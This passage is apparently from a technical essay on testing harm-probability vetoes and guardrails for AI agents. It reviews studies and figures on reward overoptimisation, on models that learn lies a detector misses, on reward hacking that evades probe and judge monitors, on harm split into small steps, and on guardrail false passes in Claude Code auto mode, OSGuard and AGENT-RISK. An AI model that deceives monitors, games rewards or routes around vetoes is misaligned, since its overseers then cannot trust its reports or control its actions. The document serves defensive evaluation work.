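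The large model's score, which counted as the truth, first rose and then fell as the optimization continued. For the best of n answers, the true gain followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants unrelated to those above. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. Smaller reward models and less training data made the results worse. Making the optimized language model larger, however, did not noticeably increase the gap between the predicted and true scores.

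Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to selection for errors. If true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain is error. The same calculation applies to a veto. Suppose an agent's proposals for a hard task have a typical risk of 20%, and their true log-odds vary as much as the predictor's errors do. A proposal with an estimated risk of 2% then has a typical risk of about 6.7%, which is halfway between 2% and 20% in log-odds. The predictor might still be calibrated on ordinary proposals, which are safer.

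The fall after the peak applies less to a veto, because an action gains nothing from an estimate further below C. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes related work in which the average reward from the best of N answers could stop improving as N grew. A variant that accepted or rejected answers reduced the problem. A veto still favors changes that bring a harmful proposal's estimate below C, since the proposal earns nothing until then.

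### Experiments with yes-or-no verdicts

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested training with a thresholded detector. Their dataset has about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts the information the model was given. They trained the detector on 5% of the data and used its verdicts to label the rest. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences based on these values.

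| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, the model tries its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies rose sharply to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of them. But if a detector catches a share t of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector is worth 2 − 3t on average, which is more than the truth is worth only if t is below one third. The models must therefore have learned which lies would pass, and Cundy and Gleave found that the models' lies got past the training detector with very high probability.

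Many of these lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A builder can check a veto's records for the same pattern. A cluster of estimates just below C may mean that the proposer has adapted to the threshold.

Like a veto, the experiment used a yes-or-no verdict, but by design it rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. A veto creates a similar incentive only when a harmful action completes the task more often, or better, than a harmless one.

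In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving the problem. They did not have to build in a preference for bad behaviour. Monitors checked for this cheating, and the training penalized whatever they flagged. Some monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and others were larger language models acting as judges. The researchers set the monitors' thresholds to flag about 5% of honest answers in a validation set and repeated each experiment ten times.

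Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first exploited the probes' existing errors, and only later changed its activations in ways that lowered the probes' scores. Simulated monitors with random errors and accuracies of 70% and 90% did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work during training.

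Whether cheating earned more than an honest attempt depended on how often honest attempts succeeded. A cheat earned 3.5 points, with 3 deducted if it was caught, so against a monitor with 90% accuracy it earned 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned an average of about 1.25 at a 35% success rate, but only 0.8 at 20%, the model's initial success rate on the hard tasks. On the easiest set, where the initial rate was 49%, an honest attempt averaged 1.67. Cheating was less common on easier tasks even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues found it in 60% of runs on the easiest set and 100% on the hardest.

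A veto blocks an action instead of deducting points. If a harmful action always completes the task when it passes, it completes the task more often than an honest attempt only when the false-pass rate is higher than the honest success rate. With a false-pass rate of 0.135%, this happens only on tasks where honest attempts succeed less than about once in 740 tries. But a proposer that learns which actions pass raises its own false-pass rate, as the models did in both experiments.

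These experiments used small models and monitors that detect lies or cheating. Neither experiment trained an agent against calibrated probabilities of harm, so their percentages can't be used to predict how often a probability veto would fail. They do show that a model can learn in training to exploit a yes-or-no verdict, not only a continuous score.

### Harm divided into steps

Suppose an agent copies an archive to a temporary folder and then deletes the original to free space. Each step looks safe, because copying deletes nothing and a copy remains after the original is deleted. That night, a scheduled program empties the temporary folder and deletes the copy. The agent doesn't intend this and has no reason to hide anything.

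If a veto blocks one large command but allows several small ones with the same effect, an agent that learns from rejections will come to propose the small ones instead.

A budget that adds up small risks doesn't help if each estimate is close to zero. The predictor has to forecast what will follow. Suppose a harm requires ten steps, and the predictor gives each further step a 50% chance of following the last. Its estimate of the probability of harm is 0.2% at the first step and doubles with each step, so a veto threshold of C = 2% allows the fourth step at 1.6% and blocks the fifth at 3.1%. If the predictor gives each further step only a 10% chance, the veto doesn't act until the ninth. If the predictor doesn't have access to the earlier steps, the veto may never act. If the agent already has the whole plan, the true probability of harm is close to 100% from the first step.

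The builder can instead require the agent to submit a complete plan, have the predictor evaluate it as a whole, and let the agent take only the steps in an approved plan. In the archive example, the plan would show that the only remaining copy would be in a temporary folder, but the predictor would still need information about the nightly clean-up to predict the harm.

Checking a whole plan in advance works best for routine tasks. An agent looking for a software fault can't list its steps beforehand, and every change of plan needs another check. Forecasts for long plans are also less certain, so a cautious veto will reject more of them. A long plan can be varied in many more ways than a single command, which gives a search more chances to find a harmful version that the predictor wrongly passes. The builder therefore needs to count revised plans as retries and keep checking the individual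 steps.

### Keeping verdicts out of training

The simplest way to keep a proposer from learning the veto's errors is never to train it on the veto's verdicts. It can train on copies of servers with the veto switched off, so that blocking doesn't affect its reward. But then it doesn't learn to avoid actions that the veto rightly blocks, so it will propose more of them in use. It may also learn harmful shortcuts if nothing else discourages them.

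Dropping flagged answers from training gives the model less information than penalizing them does. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, this stopped the model from changing its activations to suit the probes, but the model still cheated by exploiting the probes' existing errors. Dropping answers flagged by language-model judges brought no benefit. Weak or infrequent penalties also failed to stop the cheating. Stronger penalties stopped more of it, but in 40% of runs with the strongest penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

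Keeping a predictor out of training isn't enough if the developers train against a similar one. In a test by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which weren't used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Wong and colleagues caution that weak judges or poor instructions might explain this. If the result holds more generally, a builder needs to know which monitors the proposer's developers used in training, and a company that buys its agent from someone else may be unable to find out.

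### Using several predictors

A veto can require two predictors to approve each action. If each has a 0.135% chance of wrongly passing a harmful action and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1.8 times in a million. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one harmful action passes falls from 74% with one predictor to 0.2% with two.

If the two predictors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, however, both are wrong about 82 times in a million. The second predictor then reduces false passes by a factor of about 16 rather than 740, and the chance of at least one false pass in 1,000 attempts is 8%. This is still a large improvement, but a builder who assumed independence would expect a risk about 40 times lower.

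Predictors from different companies may make similar errors because they learned from similar text, as the drop in the three other judges' accuracy suggests. Giving predictors different kinds of evidence is more likely to help than choosing them from different companies. For example, one predictor could read the agent's proposal while another sees only the files and the access log, so that misleading wording in the proposal could affect only the first.

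Each additional predictor also blocks some harmless actions. If two predictors each reject 5% of them, together they reject up to 10%, so the system retries more often unless it stops after a rejection or refers the decision to a person.

More capable monitors can help too. In Wong and colleagues' tests, all the judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy as training went on. The model trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with the study's main judge. The improved designs also reduced bad behaviour in two other settings, medical chat and biography writing, but no method eliminated it without loss of performance.

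### Limiting the search

The builder can also limit how far the proposer may search or move away from its original behaviour. Cundy and Gleave found that a stronger KL penalty kept models honest when the detector caught about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early.

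Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the right amount of search to the amount of data behind the score. In their model, M comparisons between pairs of answers involve at most 2M answers, and a share p of all answers suits any given question. The data therefore provide information about at most 2pM relevant candidates on average. If the true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain over an uninformed choice is at most

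σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL divergence. They recommend setting K near log(pM), because a lower value wastes information and a higher one risks optimizing errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

For picking the best of n answers, K is log n − (n − 1)/n. Taken literally, ten relevant comparisons would then allow a search through about 26 candidates, and 1,000 would allow a search through about 2,700. The number of candidates that can be searched grows roughly in proportion to the relevant data, but the gain grows much more slowly. The limit on the gain is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 relevant comparisons and 4.5 with 10,000.

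The formula concerns average reward and doesn't limit the chance of a harmful action passing. It still gives a builder reason to base the number of candidates searched on the amount of evidence about harm, which is usually much scarcer than evidence about success. An agent might have thousands of examples of compressing files but only a handful that show how compression destroyed data. Limiting the agent to a few dozen candidates would then be prudent, although on hard tasks the limit may keep it from finding the one harmless solution.

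## Testing a veto before relying on it

Even when a builder carefully limits the proposer's search, only a test can show how often harmful actions still pass. Using a list of labelled actions, the tester needs to measure the rates of false passes and false rejections at the threshold the system will use, and the predictor's calibration near that threshold. The tester also needs to know how often whole tasks end in harm, and how often they succeed, with the veto running. A fixed list can't provide these rates because they depend on what the proposer does after a rejection.

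### Errors near the threshold

Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, groups a predictor's estimates by size and averages the gap between the estimated and actual rates of harm. A predictor can do well on this measure even when a veto based on it lets through far more harm than estimated. Suppose a predictor gives 9,900 actions a 0.1% chance of harm and another 100 a 50% chance, and the veto blocks only the 100. Fifty actions in each group turn out to be harmful. That matches the estimate for the blocked actions but is five times the roughly ten predicted for those that pass. The expected calibration error is still only 0.4 percentage points.

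*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) defines the error that matters for a veto as the average of m(S) − S over the actions that pass, where S is the estimated probability of harm and m(S) is the actual rate of harm among actions with that estimate. Measuring calibration close to the threshold takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 actions with an estimate of 2%, about 12 to 29 harmful ones would be consistent with good calibration.

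Some guardrails have no usable threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a content filter that reasons in writing before giving a verdict with one that gives only a label. The reasoning filter put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 2% to 20% would change almost nothing. When the test allowed only 1% false rejections, this filter kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. The label-only filter had a calibration error of 4.3%, and adjusting a single parameter reduced this to 1.5%. A reasoning model asked for a probability of harm may therefore give a number that is effectively a yes-or-no answer.

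A tester should also confirm that the veto runs. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) describes checks that never fire, fire every time or don't run at all, and it cites an audit in which a deployed agent's guardrail had a recall of only about 18%. If a veto never fires, the record looks the same whether the veto is broken or the agent is safe. The tester can tell which by submitting a few known harmful actions on a copy of the system.

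### A guardrail in everyday use

Some of the most detailed figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its *auto mode* replaces the usual requests for the user's permission with an automatic check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow actions such as reading files or editing the project, and a language model checks the rest before they run. The model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, and may still allow it.

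Anthropic tested both versions on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real cases where an agent had exceeded what the user authorized, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False rejections (10,000 ordinary actions) | False passes (52 real overreaches) | False passes (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

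Which version is better depends on how often the agent overreaches. If it overreaches once in 10,000 actions, then over a million actions the quick verdict alone would prevent about ten more overreaches than the full check, but would block about 81,000 more harmless actions, or roughly 7,800 for each additional overreach prevented.

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

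In most of the false passes that Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a set of code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *StepGuard* (2026), which trained a guardrail for individual agent actions, found a similar problem. Violations of authorization or privacy accounted for 47 of its 268 false passes, the same number as misunderstood or malicious tool use. In 79 of its 307 false rejections, the largest group it reports, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely.

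Auto mode's checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools, so the agent's arguments can't get an action approved. The model did worse on overreaching actions when the omitted text was added. Withholding the agent's messages fits the Scientist AI precaution of not treating an agent's claims as facts, although auto mode discards the claims instead of weighing them as evidence.

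If a veto wrongly rejects just 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, ending a session at the first rejection would stop about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions. Auto mode instead returns the reason for the rejection to the agent and lets it try something else. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in total, it prompts the user to take over.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. Their own work was not at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

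The study also suggests that a tired reviewer adds little. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands. The testers caught only six of those, so requiring both approvals would have reduced the misses to 110. Reviewers who see only a few borderline cases might do better.

In another test, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the check, then strengthened it against the attacks Apollo shared. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic needed the unseen attacks to tell whether the improvement extended beyond the ones it had studied.

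A test also needs a comparison without the veto. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on three Claude models. The attacks hid instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded with auto mode on. But with no permission check, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without a check and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reported all these figures, though outside firms ran some of the tests.

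### From single actions to whole tasks

*OSGuard* tested guardrails both on single actions and during whole tasks. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, a screenshot with a text description of the screen, and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, and blocks actions with either of the last two labels. After a block, the agent gets a short explanation and may try twice more. If the guardrail rejects all three proposals, the task ends.

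The list of single actions has 324 entries, which human annotators labelled as allowed (80), unrelated (116) or unsafe (128). Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview labelled 79.9% of them correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.1 and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction, a guardrail built on the same Claude model, scored 84% on its developers' benchmark but only 58% on this one.

The guardrail blocks actions it labels unrelated as well as those it labels unsafe. The published scores imply that Gemini blocked about three of the 80 allowed actions and let through about 24 of the 244 others, some of which were harmless. By this measure, Gemini looks like a fairly good veto.

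The guardrail made little difference on whole tasks. *OSGuard* has 45 tasks adapted from OSWorld, a collection of ordinary desktop tasks. It keeps the original instructions but gives each task a tempting shortcut that does damage. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history the agent should keep. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as the guardrail, the agent again completed 28 safely and completed 15 unsafely, and the guardrail ended the other two.

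The guardrail turned one unsafe result into a safe one, stopped another unsafe attempt, and stopped one task that the agent had completed safely without it. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, but the guardrail clearly did not prevent most of the harm.

The main reason appears to be where the actions on the list came from. Gemini correctly labelled all 49 steps taken from normal tasks, and 83.8% of the steps that the same Gemini model had proposed after being told to suggest something unsafe. But the four guardrails correctly labelled only 43% to 57% of the 58 steps from the adapted tasks. If an agent takes a dangerous shortcut because it looks like progress, the guardrail may miss the danger for the same reason. Test actions should therefore come from the proposer that the veto will guard, working on tasks where the dangerous option is also the convenient one.

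### What the agent does after a rejection

Even a list of actions taken from the right proposer leaves out those the proposer would suggest after a rejection, and so do logs recorded without a veto. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a builder can still learn from such logs and checks its forecasts against live runs.

Most of the experiments took place in ControlArena, a test environment where an agent types commands on an isolated computer. Harm means breaking rules against using the network, changing or destroying files outside two folders, and obtaining extra system privileges. An automatic checker looks for violations. A small language model gives each command a risk score before it runs, but every command in the original log ran regardless of its score.

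Zhao and colleagues replay each logged task up to the first command that a proposed veto would block. If the veto would block nothing, the recorded outcome stands. A *stopping gate* ends the task at the first rejection, so the log already contains everything that would have happened. But if the veto is a *retry gate*, the agent continues after the rejection, and the log doesn't contain what it would have done next.

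For a stopping gate, the harm rate forecast from a log of 1,000 tasks was 3.9%, and the rate in 1,000 live runs was 3.0%. The forecast assumes that ending a task does no damage. In 372 of the logged tasks, the gate would have stopped the agent before any harm occurred. If 16% of those interruptions caused harm, for example by leaving files half moved, the forecast harm rate would rise to about 10%.

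The log must also record when harm occurred. Suppose a task has four commands with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the gate blocks scores above 0.94. If the log records only that harm occurred, the cause might be the second command, which ran before the gate could act, or the fourth, whose harm the gate would have prevented by blocking the third. For 300 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm rate was 6.4% when the log included the timing and 15.9% when it did not. Running more tasks would not remove the ambiguity, but saving the commands would if a program could recheck them one at a time.

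The largest experiment used a log of 7,200 tasks and two retry gates, each allowing two retries. The system had saved the computer's state before every command with a high score, so Zhao and colleagues could return to the first command that a gate would block, reject it, and let the agent continue.

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 (stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a rejection | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
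| Harm, with the missing parts rerun | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Without a gate, the agent caused harm in about 34% of tasks. The ranges in the second row are wide because the log contains no rejections. The lower end applies if the agent gives up after its first rejection, and the upper end applies if it breaks a rule whenever it gets another chance. The reruns used the agent's actual behaviour instead of these extremes, and both forecasts came within the 1.5-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

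The forecast for gate 2 adds up the harmful tasks in three groups. The gate would have blocked nothing in 4,271 tasks, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92, the first rejection came at the last step, and 23 of those had already caused harm. The remaining 2,837 needed reruns, which produced 730 harmful tasks. The forecast is therefore 1,140 harmful tasks out of 7,200, or 15.8%.

The researchers had also decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show, with 95% confidence, that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They could not decide either case from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live runs led to the same decisions. A builder who treated every rejection as the end of the task and accepted the resulting figures as they were would have made the opposite decisions, approving gate 1 with 24.45% harm and rejecting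 gate 2 because only 33.4% of tasks succeeded.

Allowing retries increased both harm and task success. If gate 2 had ended each task at the first rejection, harm would have been 10.0% and task success 33.4%. With retries, harm was 15.8% and task success was at least 38.9%. More than a third of the remaining harm therefore happened after the gate had already rejected an action.

In all four experiments with retry gates, including one on an airline booking system, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than forecast. The differences are small, but every forecast was too low, so a builder should add a safety margin.

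Reruns save calls to the agent only if the log already exists. They took about half as many calls as would be needed for a live test large enough to reach both decisions in nine cases out of ten. Including the calls needed to create the log, they took about twice as many as the live test would.

### When the agent or its instructions change

All the forecasts assume that the agent doesn't know about the gate before it acts. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by running 400 tasks under a stopping gate, with and without telling the agent about it. The gate stopped 153 tasks when the agent didn't know and 181 when it did. Harm occurred in ten tasks either way.

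The announcement changed the agent's behaviour without making it measurably safer or more dangerous. The researchers caution that the agent may have reacted to some other aspect of the added text. Still, the forecast based on a log recorded without the announcement was wrong. An agent may learn about a veto from its instructions, earlier rejections or public documentation, so testers should give it the same information it will have in use.

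A new version of the agent causes a larger problem. The original model reproduced all 99 logged tasks, but when the researchers replaced it with another model, the replacement reproduced none. Testers therefore can't use the old log to evaluate the new agent and have to start again.

Testing agents separately can also mislead. In one experiment, a second agent continued from the files the first had left. It broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% of tasks it started afresh. Both agents broke the rules in 8.5% of relays, more than four times the 2% expected if they behaved independently. Separate tests therefore overestimated how often the second agent would break the rules in a relay, and treating the agents as independent underestimated how often both would.

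### How far the results apply to Scientist AI

None of these guardrails estimates a posterior probability of harm. Auto mode and the guardrails in *OSGuard* are language models that give verdicts, and the risk score in *AGENT-RISK* isn't a calibrated probability. We therefore can't use their error rates to predict how well a Scientist AI predictor would do. A better estimator might avoid many of their mistakes, but it would still need the relevant facts. If it has no information about whether a user agreed to an action, a more accurate posterior would reflect that uncertainty but not resolve it.

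The test methods apply more directly. A tester could run the same agents on the same tasks with a Scientist AI guardrail and compare the harm and success rates with those of existing guardrails. LawZero plans to monitor agents built on existing models, which would make this comparison possible before the full design exists.

The comparison would still provide little evidence about catastrophes. In the main *AGENT-RISK* experiment, about a third of unguarded tasks broke a rule, usually causing little harm, and every task ended within 15 steps. The harms Bengio and colleagues want to prevent are far rarer and may develop over thousands of decisions. Ordinary trials can't establish very low rates, as the calculation for risk budgets showed, and nobody can restart a society from a saved state to see what a different decision would have caused. The agents were also not trying to evade the gate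 and had not been trained against it.

### Searching for dangerous predictors

Testing one guardrail doesn't show how likely training is to produce a dangerous one, which the safety theorem addresses. Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test one of the theorem's premises, that dangerous predictors are rare among those with nearly the same training loss. Researchers would train many predictors from independent random starts, group them by loss, and attack those in each narrow group to find dangerous ones, concentrating on the losses that training usually reaches. Finding many would show that R_shell, the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, is not small.

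If the predictors come from ordinary training runs, the test provides evidence about the theorem's whole limit, C_bad × R_shell. The proof requires the share of dangerous predictors in every group to stay below this product. If 3% of the trained predictors in one group are dangerous, the product must be at least 3%, whatever its two factors are.

Researchers can deliberately adjust a network until it underestimates harm, but this shows only that a dangerous predictor exists at that level of loss, not that such predictors are common. To estimate their share, researchers need something closer to random sampling. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics, or training with added random noise so that the network moves between solutions. Even if 300 randomly sampled predictors included no dangerous ones, this would show only that the dangerous share of the group they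 were drawn from is probably below 1%.

It is also hard to decide which predictors count as dangerous, because the definition uses the posterior's forecast for a whole deployment, which nobody can calculate for a realistic system. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a small artificial world, such as the exploding bandit, where a computer can calculate the exact posterior. They could train thousands of small networks to approximate that posterior, use each one to run a veto, and count how many raise the risk too far.

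The same experiment could check whether a veto using the exact posterior keeps the whole deployment within its limit, a condition that Bengio and colleagues say someone must check or assume separately. To resemble the harms that the theorem covers, H would have to require many errors, such as explosions in at least half of 100 episodes. A single explosion would be a poor choice because one bad estimate can cause it.
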